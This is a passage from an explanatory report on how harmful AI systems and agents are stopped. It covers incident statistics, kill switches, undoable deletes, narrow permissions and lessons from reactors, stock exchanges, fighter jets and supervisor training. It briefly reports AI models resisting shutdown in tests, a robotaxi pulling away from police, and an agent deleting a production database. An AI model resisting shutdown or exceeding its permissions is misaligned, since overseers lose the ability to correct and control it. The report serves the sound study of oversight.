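Perez, a law professor who also surveyed what AI laws require, wanted to know how often anyone stops a harmful AI system at all. He took 1,400 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, and had two language models from rival companies code each report independently. He resolved their disagreements using rules he had set in advance and decided the hard cases himself. After he removed incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, 1,213 incidents remained.

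Nothing stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 cases (80%), and a built-in technical mechanism stopped it in only 32. Companies, regulators or courts were responsible for most of the other 209 stops, many of which came late. For example, Perez counts Uber's suspension of testing after the Tempe crash and the grounding of the 737 MAX as stops. Both protected others, but only after people had died.

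In 340 of the 972 cases, somebody could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, a stop was possible in principle, but either the technology or the legal authority to use it was missing. Perez judged which was missing in each case.

| Type of system | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| Produces output without acting on it | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a person's decision | 34 | 25 |
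| Acts over several steps with little supervision | 5 | 30 |

Agents usually couldn't be stopped because no adequate means of stopping them existed, whereas for most AI systems the problem was that nobody had the power to order a stop. The technology was also missing in 51 of the 64 cases of physical harm.

The result for agents is limited evidence about software, because only six of the 30 agents without the necessary technology were software agents. Fifteen were vehicles and eight were robots. The degree of autonomy was also among the classifications on which the two models agreed least. Their answers about what had stopped a system matched in 80% of incidents, but their answers about whether a stop was feasible matched in only 60%.

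Like the robotaxi crash reports, the database probably leaves out most successful interventions, so the 80% figure is not the failure rate of emergency switches either. Some AI models have resisted shutdown in tests, but Perez classed only two incidents in his collection as resistance. In one, a robotaxi pulled away from a police officer who had stopped it.

### Giving people more time

Delaying deletion is the simplest way to give users more time to intervene. Within a week of the PocketOS incident, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that volumes deleted through the API would stay recoverable for 48 hours, compared with the nine seconds Crane had. He contacted Railway within ten minutes of discovering the loss, so even an hour's delay might have been enough. The delay protects data only if the agent's token doesn't let it shorten the delay, and it doesn't help once a message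 or secret has reached outsiders.

Backups let people respond after the damage is done, provided they can use them. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for undoing an action exactly: a complete copy of the earlier state exists, the person can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. PocketOS failed the second condition because only Railway could reach the surviving copy. It also failed the third because rental businesses had been working without their records.

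Restoring a copy can also destroy newer work. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent changed a file and a second person then edited it. Restoring the old copy undid the agent's change but erased that person's edit too. Merging the versions worked when the changes were in separate paragraphs, but a person had to decide what to do when they overlapped.

Undoing a long series of actions is harder still, because somebody first has to work out which ones followed from the mistake. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, found that this kind of rollback was the rarest of the capabilities it examined. Poor record-keeping is one obstacle. Only 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said they logged or audited what their agents did.

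Narrow permissions prevent harm without anyone having to react. An agent with a token that could only manage web domains could not have deleted a database, however it interpreted its task. Most of the narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes restrict an agent to a particular area, such as one project or environment, but do not limit what it can do there. An agent with a token for managing the live system's domains might therefore still have been able to delete the live data. Crane also asked for limits on the type of operation.

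Users also tend to loosen permissions to avoid interruptions. By June 2026, about half of the people using Claude Code from the command line had written rules that let some commands run without asking, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. Asking for approval only before actions that are hard to reverse would help, but perhaps not enough. Waghmare and Sufi applied such a policy to 1,209 recorded tasks that involved no attack and found that it would have required approval 1,904 times in 8,761 steps, or about once every five steps.

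When prevention fails, the emergency switch has to work outside the agent. It can end the agent's program on the computer that runs it, cut the agent's network connection or cancel its access tokens. Yue needed to do one of these from her phone. If an agent has started copies of itself or works with other agents, the switch has to reach all of them, and cancelling their tokens may be quicker than finding every computer they run on.

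A sudden halt can leave a task half done. A partly sorted inbox is safe, but a program stopped while moving customer records between two databases may leave some of them in neither. For changes to a project's setup, Railway instead collects them in a list, and none takes effect until the user has reviewed and deployed the list. People seem to take decisions about a whole set of changes more seriously than decisions about a single action. Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of its requests to run individual commands.

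## Automatic protection that acts before people can: reactors, stock exchanges and fighter jets

An AI agent with the wrong access token can delete a database before anyone understands the command. Engineers in older industries also faced failures that left people too little time to react, and some stopped relying on a person to respond first. They installed *automatic protection*, a separate mechanism that stops or corrects a system at a preset limit without waiting for a person. Nuclear reactors, financial exchanges and F-16 fighter jets all use it.

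### How a reactor shuts itself down

In a reactor, splitting atoms release neutrons that split more atoms. Control rods stop this chain reaction by absorbing neutrons. In a pressurised-water reactor, the most common type, electromagnets hold the rods above the core. When the protection system cuts the current, gravity pulls the rods in within a few seconds. Engineers call this a *trip* or *scram*. A power failure also releases the rods, so a broken cable shuts the reactor down instead of disabling its protection. Operators can also press a trip button, but the design does not depend on anyone pressing it in time.

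Many reactors have four independent sensors for each important quantity, such as neutron levels, pressure or coolant flow, and shut down automatically when any two of the four readings pass the limit. Suppose each sensor has a 1% chance of missing a real danger and a 1% chance of giving a false alarm.

| Sensors needed for a trip | Chance of missing a real danger | Chance of a false trip |
|---|---|---|
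| The only sensor | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| Any one of four | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 25 |
| Any two of four | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 1,700 |
| All four | 1 in 25 | 1 in 100 million |

Requiring two of four sensors to signal a problem before the reactor shuts down makes both false shutdowns and missed emergencies much rarer than relying on a single sensor. It also lets engineers test one sensor while the other three monitor the reactor.

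The original MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX used one sensor at a time, so it couldn't check a faulty reading against another. With two sensors, a computer can detect a disagreement but can't tell which sensor is wrong. Boeing's redesign keeps MCAS off when the sensors disagree, because pilots can fly the aircraft without it. Reactor designers usually make the opposite choice and count a failed sensor as a vote to shut the reactor down.

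### The 30-minute rule

After a trip, the reactor still needs cooling, so other safety systems start automatically. Regulators limit how soon a design may depend on the operators. Under *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, no human action should be necessary for about 30 minutes. This guidance covers the faults a plant is designed to withstand, not more severe accidents.

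ONR explains that people are most likely to make mistakes just after a fault begins, when they are under stress and face many alarms without yet understanding the situation. The rule makes designers provide enough automatic cooling for that period. The figure does not come from measurements of how long operators need.

If operators need longer than 30 minutes to diagnose a fault, the designer must allow the longer time:

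*time available ≥ the longer of 30 minutes and the diagnosis time + time to carry out the action*

For example, if diagnosis takes 12 minutes and the action takes 5, the plant must be able to wait 35 minutes, not 17. The extra 18 minutes are a margin for slow operators and errors in the estimate.

Other regulators use similar times but count them from different points. ONR counts from the moment operators can see that a safety system is needed, while the Western European regulators' association counts from the start of the fault. The association lets designers rely on earlier action if they can justify it and operators regularly practise it in a full simulator. The International Atomic Energy Agency gives 30 minutes as an example for actions in the control room and 60 minutes for actions elsewhere in the plant.

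The United States has no single figure for how much time operators need to act. The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984) set criteria for deciding which actions designers could leave to operators. The 1994 edition, ANS 58.8, set a separate minimum diagnosis time for each category of plant condition. The current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), covers how to calculate and validate the time for each manual action.

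The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also considered requiring more automation. In *Item B-17*, it assumed that automatic controls fail about once in 10,000 demands and trained operators about once in 100 in the stressful early period. It estimated in 1982 that automating more of the operators' work would cost $72 million for 143 plants, or about $500,000 each. The commission closed the issue in 2000 without new requirements, after concluding that better training, simulators, emergency procedures and plant-by-plant safety studies had resolved it.

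The NRC's assumed failure rates can be used to show why it matters whether operators can cancel a safety system. If operators can only step in after the automatic controls fail, and their errors are independent of that failure, both fail about once in a million demands. If operators can also switch off working controls, and wrongly do so once in 100 demands, the protection fails about once in 100, or 100 times as often as the automatic controls alone. ONR therefore lets operators start a safety system early or repair one that has failed, but in the first 30 minutes they should not be able to disable one that is responding correctly to a continuing danger.

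### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania cut back emergency cooling that had started correctly. The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators had stopped, the pressure in the reactor had risen, and a relief valve had opened. The reactor shut down automatically within seconds. The relief valve should then have closed, but it stuck open and cooling water escaped. A lamp in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators thought it meant the valve had closed.

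About two minutes after the trip, the emergency pumps began forcing water into the reactor. The operators were watching the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor, and saw its water level rise. They had been trained not to let this tank fill completely, because they would then lose control of the pressure. They did not realise that the level could rise while the reactor itself was losing water, and within about three minutes of the pumps starting, they had sharply reduced the flow.

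More than 100 alarms sounded in the first few minutes. The valve stayed open for over two hours, until a supervisor who had just arrived suggested closing a second valve behind it. By then the top of the core was uncovered and overheating. Most of the damage followed over the next hour or so, and about half of the core melted. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that it would have been a minor incident if the operators had left the emergency cooling on.

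The operators acted quickly, as trained, but on a wrong diagnosis. A 30-minute ban on reducing the cooling would have kept water flowing while they looked for the leak. The ban alone might not have been enough, because they misunderstood the situation for much longer than 30 minutes.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

When order-routing software at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, malfunctioned on 1 August 2012, the firm had no automatic limit that could stop it. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes the incident.

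The software, called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. Its servers still held the code for Power Peg, a function Knight had not used since 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the code that told Power Peg to stop once a customer's order was complete, without testing whether Power Peg still worked. Knight's new code for August 2012 reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician failed to copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and no one checked that all eight had it.

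When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending orders after the customers' orders had been filled. Over about 45 minutes, it turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unintended purchases and $3.15 billion of unintended sales. It lost more than $460 million, or about $170,000 for each second of the malfunction.

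From about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts and staff generally did not read them. Senior staff nevertheless saw unusually large positions building up as soon as the market opened, so noticing the problem was not the main difficulty. Their monitoring tool gave no alarms, fell behind when trading was heavy, and did not display the limits, so they had to know these from memory.

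Knight's technicians searched for the fault while SMARS stayed connected to the market. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers then started running Power Peg as well. The technicians had 45 minutes, while Uber's software left its operator in Tempe 1.2 seconds, so reaction time does not explain the loss. Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, and the SEC found that the technicians needed one.

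An automatic limit could have stopped the trading almost immediately. The unwanted positions went into an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block orders. If the positions grew evenly, they passed it after about

*$2 million / ($6.65 billion / 2,700 seconds) ≈ 0.8 seconds*

Knight lost about 7% of its whole position. At the same rate, the malfunction would have cost roughly $140,000 on a $2 million position. Knight knew how to build this kind of protection, since one of its trading groups already had software that shut down certain strategies when their losses passed a limit.

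### Order limits and kill functions

When Knight's software failed, US rules already required automatic limits. Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in 2010, requires brokers to have controls designed to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, have an implausible price or size, or appear to be duplicates. Chief executives must certify each year that their firm complies. Knight's compliance staff had concluded that the firm met the rule but had not considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle the charges, the first the SEC had brought under the rule (SEC, 2013).

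Since 2018, European Union rules have required a kill function, a command that withdraws a firm's orders from the market. The text of the US rule does not mention one. Under the EU rules, firms that trade by algorithm must be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately on every exchange they use, and exchanges must have their own kill function. Firms must also check the price, value and volume of orders before sending them, and their monitoring systems must produce alerts within five seconds of a relevant event.

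A kill function helps less than a limit that blocks orders in advance, because someone usually has to decide to use it and it can't undo completed trades. If Knight had stopped trading after 10 minutes, it would still have held about $1.5 billion of unwanted positions, assuming they grew at a steady rate.

### The five-second pause of 6 May 2010

In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged within minutes and then largely recovered. One of the main markets involved was for the E-mini, a futures contract based on the S&P 500 share index. According to the official report quoted in *The Flash Crash*, one selling program sold about 35,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $1.9 billion, in 13 minutes. By 2:45:28 pm, waiting buy orders had fallen to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day.

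At that moment, an automatic mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds. IFM (2011) explains that the mechanism prevents a chain reaction of stop-loss orders, which sell automatically when the price falls to a chosen level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. During the pause, traders and their programs could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place.

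The E-mini reached its low for the day just as the pause began, and then recovered. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credited the pause with letting buyers return. It had an interest in saying so, and prices might have recovered without the pause. But FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the selling program kept running until 2:51 while prices rose. The recovery therefore did not depend on the largest seller stopping, which fits the explanation that the market had lacked buyers.

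Five seconds is too short for most people to work out why a market is falling, so much of the response probably came from other trading programs. Longer halts give people time to think. According to Sidley's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers* (2020), US share trading stops for 15 minutes after a fall of 7% and again after 13%, unless it is late in the day, and for the rest of the day after 20%. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) records four of these halts in March 2020.

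### Auto GCAS

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they have fainted, lost their sense of direction or concentrated too hard on a target. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, takes control just before the aircraft would hit the ground.

The system locates the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain, predicts its path and compares that path with the ground ahead. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the normal force of gravity. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is safe. Pilots can override it or switch it off.

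Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a student who fainted during a turn of more than 8 g. His F-16 fell from over three miles to below 4,400 feet in seconds. His instructor, flying nearby, radioed "Two recover" three times, but the student could not hear him. With less than four seconds left before impact, Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft up. The instructor had seen the danger and reacted correctly, but he had no way to control the student's aircraft.

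Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the US Air Force's research laboratory, lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, presumably an earlier count. Both organisations have an interest in the system's reputation, and neither page is dated. But these rescues are easier to verify than a safety monitor's interventions in a robotaxi, because the aircraft records its flight path and an unconscious pilot seconds from the ground would almost certainly have died without the system.

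The record also exceeds expectations. Shapiro reported an Air Force forecast of 10 lives saved over the F-16's remaining service life. In earlier tests, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If the tests represented real flying, the failure rate would very probably be below

*3 / 1,670 ≈ 0.2%*

The F-35 has had Auto GCAS since 2019, and the US Navy plans to install it on two more types of aircraft, according to Aviation Week (2026).

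### Why pilots accept a system that takes control

Earlier systems only warned pilots. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) reports that these systems gave so many needless warnings that pilots switched them off. A Pentagon study found that such warnings had not reduced the rate of these crashes in fighter and attack aircraft.

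To find out when an automatic recovery would annoy pilots, the developers had test pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which helped identify attempts in which they had pulled up earlier or later than intended. The developers found that pilots would accept a recovery that began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. A pilot in control of the aircraft would normally have pulled up by then, so the system rarely interferes with deliberate flying.

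A warning has to come earlier than an automatic recovery. If a surprised pilot needs 3 seconds to understand the warning and pull up, it has to sound at least 3 seconds before the last possible moment, when many pilots still have the dive under control. Sounding it even earlier would cause more false alarms, while any delay would leave the pilot too little time to pull up. Automatic recovery avoids this dilemma because it doesn't have to allow for the pilot's reaction time.

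The developers also ranked their goals: the system must first do no harm, then stay out of the pilot's way, and only then prevent a collision. Preventing collisions is the system's main purpose, but it comes last because the system can't protect pilots who switch it off. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots and found that the lack of false alarms was the most important reason for their trust. The pilots also valued the system's reliability in tests, the familiar pull-up manoeuvre, and two arrows on the display that move together as a recovery approaches.

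*A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) found that F-16 pilots in regular service generally accepted the system, as did test pilots, who might be unusually trusting because they had seen it work many times. The remaining danger is over-trust. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots might use the arrows to fly closer to the ground, relying on Auto GCAS to save them.

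### Where automatic protection falls short

Automatic protection responds only to dangers that someone has defined in advance. Knight had a control that stopped SMARS from sending orders priced more than 9.5% away from the market. The control did not apply to orders for the opening auction that arrived before the market opened, including the 212 that caused the loss, and it did not count how many times SMARS filled the same order. A year earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when another system traded on test data. Knight fixed that system but did not check whether others could send mistaken orders.

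The same difficulty applies to AI agents. A simple mechanism can easily limit which files an agent can delete, but it cannot enforce a rule like "do nothing the user would regret". Narrow permissions work because they turn part of that vague rule into a precise one.

False trips can also cause harm. If a reactor that produces 1,000 megawatts of electricity shuts down for a day and power sells for $50 per megawatt-hour, its owner loses $1.2 million in sales. In a fighter flying close to others, an unnecessary 5 g pull-up could cause a collision. A designer can make false trips rarer by setting a looser limit, but then the protection acts later or misses more real dangers.

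Stopping a system does not always leave it in a safe state. Just after it shuts down, a reactor that was producing 3,000 megawatts of heat still produces about 200, because radioactive material in its fuel keeps decaying. At Fukushima in Japan in 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically after an earthquake, but a tsunami then disabled their cooling and three cores melted. In some older American designs, operators had to switch the emergency pumps to another water supply by hand before the first tank ran dry.

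In a market, a halt that protects one firm can harm the others. During the flash crash, trading firms' own systems paused because prices were moving so sharply, according to SIFMA's *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash*. Each firm had good reason to stop, but their pauses together removed many of the buyers from the market. While E-mini futures were recovering, some shares briefly traded for a penny. The exchanges have since limited how far the prices of individual shares can move.

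Protection can also fail together with the system it guards. The figures for four reactor sensors are correct only if each sensor fails independently. If one sensor failure in ten came from a cause that disabled all four, such as a shared calibration error, the chance of missing a danger would rise from about 1 in 250,000 to 1 in 1,000. More identical sensors would barely help, so reactor designers also use different types of sensor and separate equipment.

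The flood of trades that Knight's monitoring tool was supposed to reveal also slowed the tool down. Uber's test car ran without Volvo's emergency braking partly because Uber's and Volvo's radars used the same frequencies.

### The work that remains for people

People still have to choose the limits, but they can do so before an emergency begins. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) say in *Who Can Say No?* that exchanges wrote their trading halts "when everyone was calm". Deciding to halt a falling market is hard on the day, since many people stand to lose money either way. A limit agreed months earlier takes effect without anyone having to make that decision under pressure. Rosenbacke and colleagues also argue that a power to stop is only a claim until someone has used or tested it. Knight's untested code shows that the same is true of automatic stops.

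A person can still provide the first response when the task is simple enough. ONR gives the example of a crane driver. The driver is already controlling the load, can recognise the few possible faults and always responds by stopping the crane. An inspector may accept that this driver can respond in much less than 30 minutes. The same reasoning supports a stop button on a slow industrial robot, but it does not support relying on a supervisor who must first work out whether an autonomous car has seen a pedestrian.

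People usually have to diagnose the problem, and automatic protection gives them time to do it. At Three Mile Island, the supervisor who helped close off the leak had not spent the previous two hours in the control room. Someone who arrives later can question an explanation that everyone else has accepted, but only if the plant stays safe until they get there.

People also decide when to restart, and restarting before anyone has found the cause can repeat the accident. The engineers who released the Lion Air aircraft after its first MCAS malfunction did not know that its crew had needed the cutout switches. Similarly, the operators at Three Mile Island never received a clear warning about a September 1977 malfunction at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose reactor came from the same manufacturer. A relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, and the operators there also cut back the emergency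 cooling, but the reactor was running at only 9% of full power and they found the open valve after about 20 minutes.

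## Training people to intervene and to trust correctly

The operators at Three Mile Island were following their training when they cut back the emergency cooling. Training changes what people do in an emergency more than how soon they can do it.

Training can reduce only some of the time a supervisor needs to stop a machine. The machine takes as long to halt for an expert as for a beginner, and practice does not shorten simple reaction time. In Tempe, even a very well-trained driver could not have stopped in time after waiting for Uber's software to identify the emergency.

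Noticing a danger, understanding it and choosing a response usually take longer, and these steps improve with practice. Researchers compared two large groups of baggage screeners at a European airport, one of which had trained for six months. The training made screeners much better at detecting threats, and they took less time to search the X-ray image and decide what it showed. Screeners see images all day, but a supervisor whose machine fails dangerously once in five years gets little practice at handling failures on the job, so training has to provide it.

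### How companies train test drivers

The main guidance for people who supervise self-driving cars under test is SAE International's voluntary standard J3018. Its current version, *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing* (2020), covers test drivers who sit in the car and can steer and brake it. A monitor in the passenger seat with only a stop button, like Tesla's in Austin, does not fit that description. The standard also leaves out remote test drivers because "too little is published or known" about them.

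SAE International (2020) rewrote the standard to include a best practice that the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group, had published 20 months after the Tempe crash. AVSC (2019) asks companies to pick drivers with at least three years' experience, no recent serious traffic offences and a clean drug test. It also asks interviewers to look for people who like new technology but expect it to fail.

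Recruits first learn to drive the car manually on a closed course, including emergency manoeuvres. In the classroom, they learn what each sensor does well and badly, so they can adjust their trust as conditions change. They then supervise the software on the closed course while actors play other road users. Finally, instructors inject faults by making a component fail or setting up a situation the software can't handle, and the recruit has to take over. AVSC says companies should never do this on public roads, but they can use simulators for the most dangerous cases. Recruits must pass a written test and a closed-course assessment before they go on the road with an experienced colleague.

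For road tests, AVSC recommends at least two people in the car during early testing, a ban on personal phones and a 15-minute break every two hours. A monitoring system should warn drivers whose attention drifts, or managers should review the recordings periodically. After an infraction or a long absence, a driver may have to repeat some or all of the training, but each company decides when.

Uber's training programme before the crash already included much of this, such as deliberate faults and a written test. AVSC's additions mostly concern the months after training, when Uber had left its operators alone and seldom checked on them.

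The evidence for the individual measures is uneven. AVSC acknowledges there is no definitive research on shift limits for test drivers, and points companies to rules for other jobs, such as the US limit of 11 hours' driving for lorry drivers carrying cargo. Unlike lorry drivers, who steer all day, test drivers mostly watch. Mackworth's watchers were already missing more signals after half an hour, so a break every two hours may come too late.

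Attention monitoring has better support. Reminders made the Volvo drivers watch the road more, though more than a quarter of them still hit the object. The argument for a second person in the car is based on reasoning and individual incidents, such as Lion Air flight 043, which an off-duty pilot helped save.

In July 2026 SAE International added a qualification for individual drivers, the *Automated Driving Fallback Test Driver Skill Certification*, in which an examiner tests a driver's skill and the driver can show the resulting certificate to employers. Outside auditors can also inspect a company's programme, as the certification company TÜV SÜD did at the self-driving developer Argo AI in 2021, according to AVSC. An audit can confirm that a company follows its procedures, and an examination can confirm that a driver is able to take over when expecting a fault. Rafaela Vasquez had passed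 her tests, but neither audits nor examinations measure how many faults a driver would catch on an ordinary day.

### Practising for surprises

Airline pilots often practise emergencies they know are coming. In one simulator experiment, eighteen active Boeing 747 pilots dealt well with emergencies that arrived just as they had in training. When the same emergencies came unexpectedly, the pilots' responses were less appropriate and varied much more.

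Dutch researchers tested a different way to practise in a study published in 2018. Twenty airline pilots practised for about half an hour in a simulator of a small twin-engine aircraft. Each pilot flew fourteen runs with engine or rudder failures. Ten practised one kind of failure at a time and knew in advance what would fail and how to respond. For the other ten, the researchers mixed up the failures and varied their timing, the side affected and the wind. Before each new pair of runs, these pilots knew only that something would go wrong.

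All twenty then flew a circuit in which one engine gradually lost power and the rudder later became much less effective. Nine of the ten pilots with unpredictable practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four others in the predictable group lost control in the air. Three pilots in that group responded to the loss of control by adding power, which made it worse.

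The pilots who had the unpredictable practice did better because they understood how speed and uneven thrust affect the aircraft, so they flew the landing with less power. They were no quicker to identify the engine failure, taking 22 seconds on average compared with 20.5 for the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Their advantage also disappeared in another test, which used a kind of fault neither group had practised. The airspeed display slowly drifted away from the true speed, and both groups took around two minutes to identify the problem, with no significant difference between them. So varied practice seems to teach the principles behind a family of faults, but it may do little for surprises outside that family. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* suggests that varied practice could also reduce startle. In the Dutch experiment,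 pilots with unpredictable practice reported less surprise, but the difference in startle was small enough to be due to chance.

The sample was small, at twenty pilots. They took the test straight after practising, so the experiment can't show how long the benefit lasts. A difference in experience is unlikely to explain the result, because the researchers had moved three of the more experienced pilots into the predictable group to balance the groups.

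Instructors should therefore vary the faults they inject when training test drivers, and should not announce them. But a driver may have only two seconds to act, and these pilots needed twenty to name a failed engine. So where braking leads to a safe state, such as when the car isn't slowing down for a pedestrian, instructors should teach drivers to brake first and work out the cause afterwards.

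### Fake threats at airport checkpoints

Airport baggage screeners practice spotting rare threats while they work. Their X-ray machines occasionally add a stored image of a bomb or another weapon to the picture of a real bag, a technique called threat image projection. The screener has to report the threat as if it were real, and the machine then shows that it was a test and whether the screener passed.

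Signal detection theory predicts that this will help. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, adding fake threats until one picture in ten contains one would change the figures for the best possible watcher in the earlier example as follows.

| Pictures with a threat, real or fake | Threats missed | Harmless pictures stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 51% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10 | 22% | 1.3% |

The watcher misses fewer than half as many threats but stops about ten times as many harmless bags. That trade-off is worthwhile at an airport, where a needless stop leads only to a bag search, but it would be a bad one in a car on a motorway.

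The best evidence on fake threats is about how well they measure detection. Researchers analysed about 1.2 million fake threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners who found more of them were also better at catching real prohibited items that people tried to smuggle past them. Scoring one screener fairly reliably took about 100 fake threats, provided they were hard enough to detect.

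At many European airports, screeners whose score falls below a minimum must stop screening until they have retrained and passed a test. AVSC lets each company decide whether a test driver may keep working.

Fakes have to look real. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, point out that some of the composite pictures look artificial, which could undermine the method. If half the fakes are obvious and a screener finds 90% overall, including all the obvious ones, the hit rate on the convincing ones is only

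*(0.9 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 80%*

The method transfers easily to AI agents. An agent's software could show its supervisor a fake request to delete a database, then discard the request whatever the supervisor decides. Anthropic did something similar with its paid testers, though as an experiment and not to keep them alert. The method is harder to use in test cars, because the supervisor is watching a real road, and a fault that is safe to inject may be too mild to resemble a dangerous one. Bainbridge's warning also applies, since staged failures can teach people to distrust a reliable machine. Worse, a supervisor who has seen many tests might mistake a real emergency for another test, so every test should require the full response.

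### Training people who supervise AI

People don't automatically know how to supervise. In the workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), participants oversaw an AI that graded students' tests. In every group, most of them started by grading the tests themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. That can work for a small class, but it takes up the time the AI was meant to save, and nobody could do it for an agent that issues thousands of commands. Participants had a better experience when they looked for places where the AI was likely to be wrong, such as borderline cases.

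Supervisors may benefit more from feedback on what they missed than from general warnings. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden defect but passed the automatic checks, and participants knew from the start that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants corrected 28% of the hidden defects in the first three tasks. They then saw how their solutions had actually performed, and corrected 51% in the next three.

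Everyone received the feedback, so some of the improvement may have come from practice with the tasks. Even after the feedback, participants missed almost half the defects. Programming skill also mattered, with advanced programmers correcting 57% of defects and beginners 17%, though the groups had only seven and six people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. These results suggest that companies should choose supervisors who understand the task, even if they are new to the tool.

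Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they corrected the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Careful review takes minutes, and training won't reduce that to the nine seconds in which PocketOS lost its database. The review should happen before an irreversible step, while the agent waits for approval.

The European Union's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) recommends that training include examples of the system's failures, instructions for responding to the most common ones and practice with the controls for taking over. It also suggests that supervisors record their own judgement before seeing the machine's, when there is time. This guards against automation bias because supervisors will find it harder to overlook a disagreement with an answer they have already written down.

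Controllers also need to keep their skills after training. Gaube and colleagues warn that people who rely on AI get less practice and less feedback, and may lose the expertise they need to oversee it. Regularly working without the AI would help preserve that expertise, though the work would be somewhat slower.

### How people come to trust a machine

Most supervisors learn to trust a machine by watching it succeed, and they usually see too few trials to judge how often it fails. If a machine has never failed in *n* comparable trials, its failure rate is very probably below 3/*n*. After 72 laps without a crash in Tempe, an operator could rule out only a rate above

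*3 / 72 ≈ 4%*

or about one crash every 24 laps. Nobody would call that safe, yet 72 good laps feel like strong evidence. A company can correct the impression by sharing its records from the whole fleet, broken down by situation. AVSC recommends that managers brief crews at least daily on software changes and the system's known limits.

Knowing a system's limits does not ensure that people will intervene when it fails. Most of the Volvo drivers who hit the object had heard in training that the car could not detect it, but they had not practiced handling the failure.

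Experiencing a failure has more effect, but the effect can fade within minutes. In the programming experiment, some of the agent's mistakes were obvious because they failed the automatic checks. When the next task contained a hidden defect, participants caught it in 12 of 24 cases. When they had completed one task with correct code in between, they caught it in only 1 of 11. The second group is very small and the tasks differed in difficulty, although the gap remained after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for difficulty. The lane drift in the Volvo experiment did not keep drivers cautious for long either. A single demonstration of failure at the start of a job is therefore unlikely to have a lasting effect on how careful people are.

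The machine can also display its confidence, which helps only if that confidence tends to be lower when the machine is wrong. In Tempe, Uber's software began changing its classification of Herzberg more than five seconds before the crash. A sound at that point might have made Vasquez look up in time, provided the software didn't reclassify harmless objects just as often. But a confidence display cannot reveal an obstacle that the car has not detected at all.

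Explanations of an AI's advice can lead people to make worse decisions. The European Union paper describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians, advised by an AI, chose antidepressants for fictional patients. They chose less accurately when the advice was wrong and came with a simple, limited explanation. Other research cited in the paper found that good explanations reduced over-reliance on AI in difficult tasks. The results may differ because an explanation helps people who use it to check the advice but misleads those who take it as a sign that the advice is good.

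False alarms damage trust in the warnings themselves. Consider a warning that sounds in 99% of dangerous situations and in only 1% of normal ones. If one situation in 1,000 is dangerous, the share of warnings that are real is

*0.99 × 0.001 / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 9%*

A supervisor who ignored every warning would be right ten times out of eleven. Fighter pilots responded to needless ground warnings by switching them off. Training people to respect a warning that is usually false would achieve less than making it more selective, or using two levels of warning so that the urgent sound stays rare.

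### Stopping a machine that was right

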